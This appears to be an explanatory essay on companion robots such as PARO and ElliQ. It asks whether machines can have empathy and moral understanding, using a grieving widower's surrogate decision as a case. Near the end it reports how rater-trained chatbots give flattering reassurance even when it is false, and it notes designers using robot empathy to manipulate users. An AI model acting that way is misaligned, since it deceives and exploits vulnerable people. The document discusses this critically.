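# Machine empathy and moral understanding as goals for companion robots

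## What are companion robots, and why give them empathy and moral understanding?

A companion robot is a physical robot designed to keep a person company and support them, whatever practical tasks it also does. Makers design these robots mainly for older people, people with dementia and children. Some researchers want to go further and build a robot that feels with a person in pain, illness or grief, and understands human morality well enough to treat that person rightly. The robots now in people's homes began with more modest aims, and two of them, PARO and ElliQ, show how differently such machines can work.

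### PARO and ElliQ

PARO is a robot shaped like a baby harp seal. Takanori Shibata, an engineer at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, began designing it in 1993, and his company has sold it since 2004. It weighs about as much as a newborn and has sensors for light, temperature, sound and touch (Fortune, 2022). When someone strokes its fur, PARO moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. It can learn its name and other words it hears often, and it comes to favour actions that have drawn a good reaction. It does not converse, but its cries imitate those of wild seals that Shibata recorded in north-eastern Canada. Care homes use it mostly with people who have dementia, hoping to calm them without drugs, and researchers have tested it in trials.

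PARO responds to touch and sound, and it can do this without any information about why a person reaches for it. It can move its tail in the same way for a frightened woman and a curious child if both stroke it alike. If the woman finds comfort in the movement, she has supplied most of its meaning herself.

ElliQ, which the Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes for older people who live alone, relies on conversation. It looks like a small table lamp beside a touchscreen. It has no face, but it swivels, nods and lights up as it chats, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, call it "semi-embodied" because, unlike a chatbot, it shares a room with its owner and communicates through light and movement as well as speech. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition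 Robotics, one as its chief executive. ElliQ's speech comes from language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text.

Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, ElliQ starts conversations. When its owner comes into the room in the morning, it says hello and asks how she slept. It also stores what she tells it. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, quotes Sandra Cota, a 79-year-old in the Bronx, who says that if she mentions a sore back, the robot asks about it later. ElliQ's makers want it to have the personality of a "caring granddaughter", according to i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness*, and they give it a quieter and more formal manner in Japan than in the United States.

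Some of ElliQ's work is closer to nursing than to family companionship. Berlinger and colleagues report that ElliQ can keep track of medication, tell a caregiver that its owner feels unwell, and offer to set up a call. It cannot access its owner's financial data, even if the owner asks it to. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ* adds that it can give its owner short screening questionnaires, including ones for depression and anxiety.

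### Where the robots are

Intuition Robotics first showed its robot ElliQ in January 2017 and began trials in 2018. In 2022 the company put ElliQ on sale, and New York State's Office for the Aging started a pilot. According to Origo, more than 900 older New Yorkers have now received an ElliQ for free.

Washington State's pilot served a few dozen people in two counties on or near the Pacific coast. Its starting date is uncertain. Berlinger and colleagues give 2024, but a New York Times feature by Eli Saslow, quoted at length in Instapundit's *21ST CENTURY RETIREMENT*, describes firefighters setting up an ElliQ for a widow named Jan Worrell in the spring of 2023. The earlier date seems more likely because Saslow's account is so specific.

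The larger change came in March 2026, when Washington became the first state to let Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, pay for the ElliQ robot, according to Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI*. People in either of two Medicaid programmes for long-term care can apply, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the state set no cap on numbers. Wisconsin, Florida and New York supply ElliQ to selected groups. The University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston (UTMB, 2026) is recruiting older adults for a study of whether ElliQ helps them manage their health at home.

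Only a few thousand of these robots had shipped in the United States since 2023, according to Saslow's February 2026 feature. Most went out through nonprofits and state agencies, and the subscription that the Washington pilot covered cost about $700 a year. People who have one use it often, averaging 41 interactions a day in the New York programme, according to Origo, and 60 in the Washington pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. These counts are hard to interpret, since someone might talk to a robot 60 times a day because it consoles her or because nobody else is there.

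Other companion robots fall between the seal and the lamp. Joy for All makes robotic cats and puppies for much the same purpose as PARO. The Japanese Lovot has a warm body and more than fifty sensors, and Panasonic designed its Nicobo to appear vulnerable so that owners would feel for it. In South Korea, about 10,000 older people living alone have a Hyodol, a soft doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild. It reminds them to take their medicine and lets relatives monitor them remotely. A robot that depends on a company's servers can stop working if the company fails, as happened to Moxie, a talking robot for autistic children, in 2024. A successor company revived the service but ran it only until 30 June 2026.

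Robots that can also do housework remain rare. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the home robot that is both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer. ElliQ cannot fetch a glass of water or help anyone out of a chair. It can help a person who is suffering almost entirely through what it notices and says, and that is where empathy would matter.

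### What each kind of empathy would add

Fierce Healthcare already describes ElliQ as "proactive and empathetic" by design. "Empathetic" could refer to several capacities, and a machine might have one without the others. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, describes empathy as "sharing experiences and feeling compassion", which combines two of them. An example helps to separate these capacities. A woman hangs up the phone and tells the robot beside her chair that her sister has died.

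Emotional contagion is catching another's emotion automatically, without needing to tell whose emotion it is. A baby who cries because another baby is crying has caught distress in this way. If the robot had emotional contagion, the tremor in the woman's voice would push some internal state towards distress, and its speech and movements would slow along with hers. It would no longer sound cheerful while she was so upset. But contagion would not direct the robot's attention to her, and simply mirroring her distress might deepen it.

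With affective empathy, which some psychologists call emotional empathy, her state would cause a similar one in the robot, and the robot would register that it was responding to hers. A robot that had only caught her distress, without registering that it was hers, could end its own by turning down its microphone. If the robot's distress was about her, turning down the microphone would not remove the cause, because she would still be grieving. One of the hardest disputes in the field is whether a machine can be in such a state at all, or can only store a number that its programmers have labelled "sadness".

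Suppose instead that the robot shares none of her feelings but works out what she feels and why. This is cognitive empathy, and it would supply the content of a good reply. The robot might infer from her flat voice that she is in shock, where a cruder system would detect calm. It might recall that she and her sister had not spoken since the spring, and conclude that she feels guilt as well as grief. Contagion and affective empathy could not lead it to that conclusion, because her tone of voice would not reveal a quarrel. Cognitive empathy is also the easiest capacity to use against her, since swindlers who prey on the bereaved need to understand what their victims feel.

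The swindler lacks empathic concern, which means caring about another person's welfare and being moved to help. Writers also call it sympathy or compassion. Concern would give the robot a reason to use what it knows for her good. It might offer to ring her daughter, or stay quiet if talking was making things worse, and it would ask again in three weeks, when the visitors have stopped coming. Concern does not require sharing the other person's feelings. A paramedic can want very much to help an injured cyclist without feeling anything like the cyclist's pain, and may work better as a result.

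Concern without cognitive empathy is clumsy, though. A robot moved to help but unable to tell grief from boredom might suggest a crossword.

To the user, these capacities can look alike. When ElliQ asks Cota about her back, it asks what a concerned friend would ask, but a stored note with a timed reminder could produce the same question. Cota can report directly on perceived empathy, which is how empathic a person or an outside rater judges a reply or an agent to be. Perceived empathy can be strong. For example, Dorothy Elicati, who lost her husband after 65 years of marriage, says in The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) that ElliQ "makes me feel cared for". Yet Fortune (2023) had reported some months earlier that she told it nothing very personal because she did not quite trust a listening device. These reports are compatible, because a person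 can feel cared for by a machine and still hold back what she would tell a friend.

### Moral understanding and moral competence

Even a robot with every kind of empathy would still have to decide what to do. Suppose the woman says that she had promised to visit her sister and never went, and asks whether that was wrong. Then she asks the robot to keep the news from her brother until she can face telling him. Moral competence is reliably acting and speaking as morality requires, whatever produces the behaviour. A competent robot would answer her honestly without cruelty and keep the confidence. Moral understanding is grasping why an act is right or wrong, well enough to judge new cases and explain the judgement. If the brother rang to say he was setting off on a long drive to see the sister, a robot with understanding could recognise that his claim to know now outweighed the woman's request,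 and could tell her so and explain why. Builders can give a robot competence without understanding. The guidance that Berlinger and colleagues analyse, which includes the company's code of ethics, has ElliQ avoid discussing medical matters while a guest is in the room. ElliQ can follow that rule perfectly even if only the people who wrote it grasp why discretion matters. People often have understanding without competence, as when they know they owe someone an apology and never make it.

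### The proposal

The basic proposal is that a robot that understands what suffering is and what people owe one another will support a suffering person better than one that follows a script. A script is a fixed link between something the robot detects and a prepared response. For example, when a scripted robot hears that someone's relative has died, it lowers its voice, offers condolences and suggests calling the family.

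Scripted responses can't cover every situation. A woman whose sister has died may feel relieved because her sister had been in pain for years, or angry about a quarrel they never mended, and standard condolences would address neither feeling. Advocates hope that a robot that understood what such a loss involves could handle cases its designers never wrote down. Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, has proposed developing this understanding from a robot's own pain signals.

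Comparing a robot that has understanding with a scripted one shows less now that robots can run on language models. A robot with a language model composes sentences that nobody prepared, and it may well give a decent answer to the woman who feels relieved. The robot with understanding therefore has to do better than a fluent machine as well as a scripted one, which is much harder.

Companies have their own reasons for wanting a robot to seem caring. ElliQ encourages its owners to exercise, take their medicine and complete health checks, and its maker, Intuition Robotics, acknowledges in its code of ethics that people often trust and follow the robot's unprompted advice. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that it had to shift its case from how ElliQ helps older adults to how it helps a health plan. A robot that only seems empathetic might be enough for that purpose.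 The researchers propose giving robots actual empathy and moral understanding, and their proposal rests on three claims that need separate evidence.

1. Engineers can build the capacities. For empathy, this means saying what would count as a machine having each kind and then making one that qualifies. For morality, it means getting beyond good conduct to a grasp of the reasons for it.

2. The capacities help. People in pain, illness or grief would have to fare better with a robot that has them than with one that lacks them. It is not enough that they fare better with a robot than with nothing.

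3. Someone can check that they are present. An observer would need a test that a machine could not pass merely by having learned what an empathic or moral reply sounds like.

Any of these claims could be false while the others were true. If PARO calms a frightened person without any kind of empathy, at least some comfort does not depend on the first claim. Engineers might build cognitive empathy into a robot and find that it makes the robot more persuasive but no kinder. The claim about checking matters most to whoever is paying. A state agency choosing between two robots that both say the right things to a grieving widow would have no grounds for preferring the one with real concern if nobody could tell which it was.

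## What would count as empathy in a machine?

A woman tells her companion robot that her day of hospital tests was awful, and it replies, "I'm sorry you had a bad day." Lim and Yalçin (2026) use this reply as an example in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* and point out that the woman could ask, "Do you really feel sorry?" Researchers disagree about whether empathy lies in what the robot does, what it feels, its exchange with the woman, or how it came to be able to say such things.

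### Recognising a feeling and responding to it

On the functional account, a machine has empathy if it recognises someone's emotional state and responds fittingly. Lim and Yalçin use a definition of this kind for most of their chapter. Cui and Liu (2022), in *A Study on Two Conditions for the Realization of Artificial Empathy*, require the machine to recognise a human emotion and display one that is consistent with it, though not necessarily identical. They note that someone who smiles at a machine expects a reaction that suits the smile and lets the exchange continue or end, rather than the same smile back.

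The best argument for this account is that it applies the same standard to machines and doctors. Health researchers usually define a clinician's empathy as understanding what a patient feels and communicating that understanding. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a review of the research, people who deny that AI can be empathic because it cannot feel apply a stricter standard than health care normally does. It seems unfair to deny that a robot is empathic because it feels nothing when a doctor can meet the usual definition without anyone checking what she felt.

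On this account, a robot's remark counts as empathy only if it depends on the woman's state, so that a flat voice brings one reply and a delighted voice brings another. A robot programmed to say "I'm sorry you had a bad day" at six every evening would sometimes be right, but it would not qualify, because it would say the same after a good day.

"Fittingly" is harder to define. Lim and Yalçin describe a study of MAX, an animated character that played a game against people and cheered when they won. Players found the cheering odd in an opponent, but a MAX without emotions irritated them more. What fits also depends on what a person needs. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant, which has to aid a patient, with therapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, where the patient has to feel truly cared for. If only someone who cares can respond fittingly to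 a chronically ill woman, a machine would need to do more than recognise her mood and choose good words.

A functionalist can reply by also requiring the robot to act with concern. After hearing about the hospital, the robot would drop the quiz it had planned, keep the evening quiet and ask next week whether the results had come. It would do this reliably, even when nobody was rating it. None of this requires the robot to feel anything, and a robot that met the standard would be worth having. But the robot also said it was sorry, and people normally say "sorry" to report a feeling.

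### Does empathy have to be felt?

*Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) treats "I am sorry to hear that" as a display of sympathy and lists what sympathy requires. The sympathiser must feel for the other person, have some grasp of what she is going through, and judge that her trouble is serious, that she is not to blame for it, and that she matters. He need not display his sympathy, though the display is the easiest part to give a robot. A robot might also manage a version of the judgements, for instance by rating a hospital scare as more serious than a paper cut, but nobody knows how to make a robot feel for someone.

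In an essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argues that empathy requires feeling. Her definition is close to that of affective empathy, but she adds two conditions: the empathiser must feel what it is like to have the other person's emotion, and the feeling must suit that person's situation better than the empathiser's own. Misselhorn argues that machines fail the first condition because they do not know what it is like to feel anything.

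From there, the argument against using empathic machines in care runs as follows:

1. To empathise with someone, you have to feel something like what she feels.
2. Present machines feel nothing.
3. So present machines can recognise emotions and imitate empathy, but they cannot empathise.
4. Sick and frightened people benefit when somebody empathises with them, and an imitation cannot replace this.
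5. So machines should not take over the parts of care that depend on empathy.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) defends this conclusion for medicine and nursing, and calls empathic AI "impossible, immoral, or both". It cites research on human doctors to show that patients benefit from empathy. Patients told more of their history to doctors who seemed emotionally in tune with them. They were more likely to follow treatment if they trusted the doctor, and trust depended heavily on whether the doctor seemed genuinely worried by worrying news. Cancer patients who sensed empathy when told their diagnosis coped better and looked for treatment and support more actively.

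All of this evidence concerns what patients perceived. The evidence Montemayor and colleagues report does not distinguish doctors who shared a patient's fear from doctors who understood the fear and wanted to help. They write that, to be comforted, the patient has to sense that someone is paying attention to her, curious about her and worrying about her. That is empathic concern, which a doctor can have without sharing her dread of dying. So comfort may not require shared feeling, though it would still require accurate concern.

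Montemayor and colleagues concede that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning states with a felt quality, and add that their argument would hold even against a conscious machine built on chips. This is hard to reconcile with other passages, where they ground empathy in biological emotion and describe it as an experience that happens to us. Their main argument is about attention. An empathic doctor follows the patient's shifts of mood and notices the details that matter because she wants to help. They argue that a machine has no such wish, so it can pick out the right details only by accident.

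"Accident" seems the wrong word if engineers train a robot to notice distress and it does so nineteen times out of twenty. The objection is stronger as a point about motive. A robot that attends to the woman only because a company built it that way will attend to something else when the company decides it should.

Requiring empathy to include feeling would also exclude many human carers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* says that health workers may give up some of their ability to empathise to avoid burnout, manage their own distress or divide their energy among patients. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* reports that a third or more of GPs worldwide have burnout. A nurse at the end of a long shift might say "I'm sorry you had a bad day" and feel only tired, but she has still understood the patient and will still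 fetch a blanket.

If the nurse is empathising, empathy does not require feeling at every moment. Otherwise, much of what patients value in nurses isn't empathy, and a machine's lack of empathy matters less than it seemed to. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis suggests setting aside the argument over the word and asking whether a person is getting signs of understanding, compassion, or something else. The nurse gives the first two without sharing any emotion.

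Someone who thinks feeling is essential can answer that the nurse has felt such sorrow before and could feel it again, and that she draws on it when she speaks. This is a good answer, but it moves the requirement from her present feelings to her past ones. Misselhorn instead holds that a suffering person has a moral claim to recognition by someone who can really understand them. That could be true even if machines comforted people perfectly well.

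### The comparison with psychopathy

Montemayor and colleagues warn that a machine with excellent cognitive empathy and no emotional empathy might be "psychopathic". Psychopathic patients, they write, can be very good at reading emotions while lacking remorse entirely. Misselhorn draws the same comparison but notes that a psychopath who imitates empathy to manipulate people chooses his own purposes, while a machine gets its purposes from its designers. They may want it to keep drivers calm, make employees more productive or sell something. If a robot says "I'm sorry you had a bad day" and then recommends a premium subscription, the manipulation comes from the people at the company who want to sell it.

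Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) also think that empathy without emotion encourages "sociopathic" behaviour in machines. But they want engineers to build vulnerable robots with full empathy, whereas Montemayor and colleagues want to keep machines out of the role. Both groups assume that shared feeling is what restrains people from using their insight to do harm.

That assumption is doubtful. The paramedic who helps a cyclist without sharing his pain is no danger to him, because she is concerned for him. The psychopath lacks both concern and shared feeling, so we cannot tell from his case which absence makes him dangerous. His case is a good reason to fear a robot that has only cognitive empathy, but it is a reason to demand shared feeling only if concern cannot exist without it. Attempts to build robots with something like pain depend on that uncertain premise.

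### Does empathy matter because it costs something?

The robot's sentence might also have little effect because it takes the robot no effort. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues that empathy tires people, so they often avoid it and tend to save it for those close to them. When a friend gives up her evening to hear about the hospital, her effort shows the woman that she matters. A chatbot replies without effort, and it would react with "comparable enthusiasm to anyone else". Perry's later paper, *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026), argues that people value empathy partly as a sign of how the other person will treat them later.

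Her team has evidence that people care whether a human wrote the reply. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people found identical AI-written replies more supportive and caring if they believed a human had written them, according to British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025). In another experiment, described in Nautilus, 40 per cent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human's response, while the other 60 per cent preferred an immediate one from a chatbot.

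Perry counts tirelessness against machines, but Inzlicht, Cameron, the philosopher Jason D'Cruz and the psychologist Paul Bloom see value in it in *In praise of empathic AI*. The four had previously disagreed about whether empathy is a good thing. They leave aside whether a machine's empathy is real and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the person receiving them. When they tried ChatGPT, it did not grow weary or avoid strangers, and it expressed empathy equally for different groups, all areas where people fall short. They add that people often tell a virtual agent more than they would tell a person, because they worry less about being judged.

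Their tests of ChatGPT were informal, and they concede a good deal to Perry. They call it an open empirical question whether people feel most cared for when someone has willingly made an effort. They also worry that people who get used to inexhaustible sympathy will come to value their friends' more limited sympathy less.

Two of the four later tested part of this, using written replies and no robot. In the first of four studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), 152 participants imagined painful events, such as arriving at their parents' house to learn that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they chose a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Across the studies, people chose humans more often. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better, as making them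 feel more heard, and even as more effortful. They presumably did not think ChatGPT had actually made more effort. They may have been rating how caring the wording seemed, and a machine can produce such wording without caring. That they still chose humans more often suggests they wanted something more than the wording.

In *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) doubt that empathy is valuable because it takes effort or sacrifice. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug someone from another group. They argue that nobody who received such a hug would think it less genuine after learning why the other person gave it. They also imagine an AI, tuned to one person, that would treat her as more important than anyone else. It is unclear how much that would comfort her, since another copy could treat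 her neighbour the same way.

Effort is better treated as evidence of concern than as part of it. A nephew may visit his aunt at great inconvenience because he wants her house, and a mother's sympathy is not worth less when it comes easily. So Perry's argument explains why people prefer sympathy from a human, but a robot's sympathy could take little effort and still be sympathy. The preference still matters for companion robots, because a lonely person often wants to know whether she matters to anyone.

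### Empathy between two parties

On the relational account, empathy lies in how two parties adjust to each other. If empathy is partly a sign of what two people can expect from each other, it may be a mistake to look for it inside either of them. This idea draws partly on interaction theory, a philosophical view that Schmetkamp (2020) compares with its rivals in *Understanding A.I.* The rival theories hold that we infer what people feel from general knowledge, or simulate it in our own minds. Interaction theorists reply that in a direct encounter we usually see what someone feels in her face and movements, within a situation we share, and that each person recognises the other as a "you".

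On the relational account, whether "I'm sorry you had a bad day" is empathic depends on how the conversation continues. Suppose the woman answers, "It wasn't bad, just long." A robot that then offers condolences for her terrible day has failed. If it lowers its voice, asks whether she has eaten and stops when she closes her eyes, the two are visibly attuned. This account fits ordinary experience, in which the same words console one person and annoy another, and it avoids having to inspect a machine's inner life. Montemayor and colleagues come surprisingly close to this view when they write that the recipient benefits from the empathiser's attention to her shifting emotions, and that this attunement needs no special feelings.

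The difficulty is that the relationship may come mostly from one party, as it does when people stroke PARO. Schmetkamp, whose main question is whether people can empathise with robots, compares robots with fictional characters, to whom we readily ascribe a perspective. But a reader's sympathy for a character is not a relationship, since the character can't respond.

A defender of the relational account can require real adjustment on both sides. The robot must change what it does in response to the person, and must be able to repair a misunderstanding. Many robots could meet that condition, but so could a swindler who adjusts skilfully to his victim, so the account needs something more. *Why care resists coding* suggests that care rests on mutual vulnerability, and that a medical AI lacks the answerability that comes with a role in a clinical relationship. These may be what the account is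 missing. A friend who offers sympathy can expect a reproach if she forgets about the trouble a few days later, and she will mind it. Few people would reproach a robot, and it is hard to say what would change for the robot if they did.

### Where the capacity came from

The tired nurse seemed to deserve credit for sorrow she had felt in the past. Lim and a colleague turned a similar idea into a general account of authenticity in 2015, and she and Yalçin return to it in their chapter. A theme-park castle may have the towers and parapets of a real one, but it would be more convincing if skilled craftspeople had built it using 18th-century methods. In the same way, authentic empathy may require both the right features and the right origin. Children learn about distress by being hungry, cold and frightened while adults soothe them and name what is wrong. A robot with only a table of bad states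 and matching reactions would resemble the theme-park castle. On this account, a robot's "sorry" would be authentic if the robot had learned what bad days are by having some. Engineers have begun to experiment with robots that learn in roughly this way.

The account is most persuasive about language models. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares their consoling replies to the average of many guesses at the weight of a cow, which is often better than nearly all the individual guesses. The model draws on what vast numbers of people have written to comfort one another, and the result is "a synthesis of human empathy". If the robot's sentence came from such a model, it would have an authentic history, but one belonging to other people. The robot would be like someone who sends a well-chosen condolence card. The card may help, and someone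 once meant words like those, but the sender did not write them.

Lim and Yalçin themselves note that people can feel sorry for someone whose situation they have never been in, which is a reason to doubt the historical account. A childless friend, for example, can grieve with a bereaved parent. The friend has presumably lost something, so a defender of the account can say that some history of distress is enough, even if it is not the same distress. That reply is harder to apply to robots because they can build on each other's learning, as Lim and Yalçin also note. Suppose one robot spends ten years learning about distress among people, and an engineer then copies its memory and software into a new robot. Both now say "I'm sorry you had a bad day" for the same internal reasons. The defender has to either call one of them authentic and the other a replica, or accept that copying files can give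 one machine another's past.

The castle comparison does not settle whether origin matters, because the answer depends on what the castle is for. Walls can keep out an army no matter who built them, but visitors who want to stand where a medieval garrison stood cannot do so in a modern building, whatever methods its masons used. Lim and Yalçin mostly claim that the right origin would make a robot's empathy more convincing, which is probably true. Origin would matter to a woman who wanted to know that the robot had been through something itself, but much less to one who wanted it to notice that she had not eaten.

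## What would a robot have to understand about morality to comfort someone?

A companion robot might notice that a widower has not eaten and still not know what to say when he explains why. Suppose he tells it, "I killed her," three weeks after his wife's death. A stroke had left her unconscious on a ventilator, and her doctors said she would not recover. Years earlier, she had told him never to let machines keep her alive like that. He agreed that the doctors should turn off the ventilator, and she died the same evening.

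Many people in his position feel something similar. David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies of surrogates, people who had chosen treatment for an adult unable to decide, and found that the emotional effects could last for months or years, according to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports that at least a third of the surrogates suffered effects such as stress, guilt or doubt about their decisions. In *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, 748 surrogates rated their regret six months after decisions about life support in intensive care. Of these, 27 per cent had no regret, 54 per cent had mild regret and 19 per cent had moderate or strong regret.

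### What the robot can learn from his voice

Using emotion recognition, the robot could detect from the widower's voice, face and choice of words that he is distressed, that he gets worse in the evening and that any mention of the hospital upsets him. It could then speak quietly, drop the exercise reminder and call for help if he sounded suicidal. It might even label his feeling "guilt", because people who say "I killed her" in that tone usually feel guilty.

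But the robot could not tell from the label whether he had done anything wrong. If his wife had begged for every possible treatment and he had told the doctors to stop anyway, he might say the same three words in the same voice. A robot that chose its reply from his emotion alone would give the same reply either way. "You did what she wanted" would console him if he had followed her wishes, but it would be false and hurt him if he had not.

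A robot with cognitive empathy would work out that a man feels guilty because he believes he wronged his wife. It would also need moral concepts to judge whether he did wrong her.

### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) considers someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat and simply takes a friend's word for it. If the friend correctly says it is wrong, the person may now know that it is wrong, but could not say why and would have to ask again about leather. Hills calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". A robot would depend on such testimony if its makers had stored the sentence "A husband who lets doctors stop his wife's treatment has not murdered her." It could repeat this to the widower and be telling him the truth, but it would not understand why it was true.

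Moral understanding, for Hills, means judging correctly that a moral claim is true and grasping the reason why. She analyses this grasp as a set of six abilities. Here the claim is that the widower did not wrong his wife, and the reason is that she had refused this treatment in advance and he respected her refusal. A robot that understood this could:

1. follow the explanation when someone else gives it, for instance when his daughter says, "Mum told you what she wanted, and you listened";
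2. give the explanation in its own words;
3. conclude that he did not wrong her, if it learned only that she had refused the treatment and he had respected that;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case with different facts, such as one where she had asked the doctors to carry on;
5. pick out the right reason if it learned only that he had done nothing wrong, and so mention her wishes rather than the shortage of hospital beds;
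6. pick out the right reason in the changed case too.

Testimony is a poor way to acquire these abilities. Hills compares them to knowing how to swim, which people learn by practising rather than by listening to a description. Someone whose friend has told her why an act is wrong can know the reason and still be unable to judge a case where the facts are different. A robot that gave the widower a good answer might be in the same position, and it takes special tests to find out.

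Nobody can understand why a claim is true if it is false, so builders face a problem when people disagree about morality. Some people believe that withdrawing a ventilator is killing, whatever the patient asked for. If they are right, a robot that fluently explained why the widower was innocent would be mistaken and would lack moral understanding. Builders would have to take a side on such questions or limit the robot to points that nearly everyone accepts, such as that his wife's wishes mattered.

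In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa (2017) objects that Hills's conception is too narrow. For Sliwa, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who once made the same decision for her father might see at once what troubles the widower, though she would explain it badly. A robot would more likely have plenty of explanations and no such memory. Hills has since moved some way in this direction, and in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?* (2024) finds it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception. A comforter needs something like moral perception, because before explaining anything she has to notice that "I killed her" is the widower's accusation against himself.

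### Guilt, regret and blame

People feel guilt about doing wrong, but they can also feel terrible about harm they caused without doing wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this second feeling agent-regret. His example was a lorry driver who hits and kills a child despite driving with perfect care. The driver regrets the child's death, as any bystander would, but he also regrets that he caused it.

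A robot without this concept could only agree with the widower that he did wrong or assure him that he has nothing to regret. In *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect*, Jake Wojtowicz uses a real case to explain why such assurances can fail. A woman he calls Patricia, as Alice Gregory does in a New Yorker article, hit and killed a motorcyclist when the sun blinded her. Friends who came to cook and clean kept telling her it was "just an accident". She could not stand it and wrote to the state's attorney asking to go to prison. Wojtowicz, who assumes for the sake of argument that she was not at fault, suggests that her friends made the death sound like something that had merely happened through her. Prison would have falsely branded her a wrongdoer, but it would have acknowledged that she had done something.

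Telling the widower "You didn't kill her, the stroke did" might fail in the same way. It is natural and medically reasonable, but it leaves out that a doctor asked him to decide and he said yes. The robot might do better to say, "You were the one who had to say yes. She had asked you to, and you did it for her."

The widower differs from Patricia in that he knew his wife would die. He may be sure that he would give the same answer again and still hate that it had to be him. *Reconceptualizing the Experience of Surrogate Decision Making* (2009) distinguishes a surrogate's reports from genuine decisions. By that distinction, he was reporting a decision his wife had already made, and some people would find this a relief. Others would not. *A ‘good death’ needs good cooperation with health care professionals* describes a 76-year-old woman in a German focus group who had told a hospital by telephone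 not to resuscitate her father again, because she knew he did not want it. He was dead by the time she arrived. She felt responsible and needed psychotherapy afterwards.

The robot also has to distinguish whether an act was permissible from how much blame the person deserves for it. If the widower had followed his wife's wishes only because he was impatient to sell the house, he would have done something permissible for a shameful reason. If he had overruled her after five nights without sleep, while a doctor pressed him to decide, he would have wronged her but might deserve little blame. A robot that placed every act on a single scale from good to bad would misjudge him in both cases.

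Other people may blame him too, for instance if his daughter thinks he gave up too soon. The philosophers Jordan MacKenzie and David Sussman suggest that someone who causes harm through no fault of his own can help the bereaved by accepting their anger, almost as if he were guilty, because it is easier to resent and then forgive a person than to rage at bad luck. Wojtowicz objects that the innocent person would have to repent of acceptable behaviour, and that the bereaved might come to hate him as though he had been malicious or careless. Wojtowicz recommends explaining what happened and offering whatever help or repair is possible, without confessing to a wrong. If the widower asked the robot whether to apologise to his daughter, it could suggest that he tell her what her mother had said.

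Reassurance can conflict with honesty. Brian Christian's *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) describes how companies train chatbots by asking paid raters which of two answers they prefer. The chatbot learns to give the response that would be "maximally approved of by a focus group". Strangers would probably approve of "You did nothing wrong", which is true of this widower. But they might approve of it just as much if he had ignored his wife's wishes, though he would know it was false. He might feel better for an hour, then think that only someone who did not know the truth could have said it. Christian also points out that good carers often refuse what people ask for. A man who pleads with a robot to tell him he is innocent may instead need it to ask him what happened.

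### If he had ignored her wishes

Suppose the wife had told him, clearly and more than once, that she wanted every treatment that might prolong her life. Nothing else is different. The doctors said she would not recover, he agreed to stop treatment, and he sits in the kitchen saying, "I killed her."

The robot could no longer truthfully say, "She had asked you to." His guilt fits what he did, and the robot should not try to argue him out of it, but it should not condemn him either. It might say, "She told you what she wanted, and you decided against it. I can see why you keep going back to that. What was happening that night?" His answer would matter, because he may have thought she was in agony, or that she would have changed her mind if she had seen herself.

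The robot could also help the widower blame himself for the right thing. He seriously wronged his wife by overriding her choice about her own life, but he did not take years of healthy life from her or want her dead. Wojtowicz says that Patricia is mistaken when she feels that the accident "negates everything good I've ever done", and notes that even real wrongdoers are more than wrongdoers. The widower was also a husband for forty years. He can no longer make amends to his wife, but he could tell their daughter that her mother had not agreed.

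The robot could not forgive him. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that people judge what language models produce by the standards they apply to one another, but that the models do not take part in holding anyone to those standards. It concludes that such systems cannot have the standing of a participant. If so, "I forgive you" would be an empty remark from a robot, although a human friend could not forgive him on his wife's behalf either. An explanation from a robot would not be empty in this way, because he can check the reasons for himself, whoever offers them.

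Real widowers often do not know which of these situations they are in. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a review of the research, found that surrogates wrongly predict what patients would want at the end of life in a third of cases. Older people interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* felt they knew their partners' wishes, but one still spoke of a "nagging doubt". If the widower's wife had said only that she "wouldn't want to be a burden", the robot could not honestly tell him that he did as she wished, but it could say that he had tried to. To see why that is still a comfort, it would have to understand that an honest mistake deserves less blame than a deliberate betrayal.

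### Why reasons might console him

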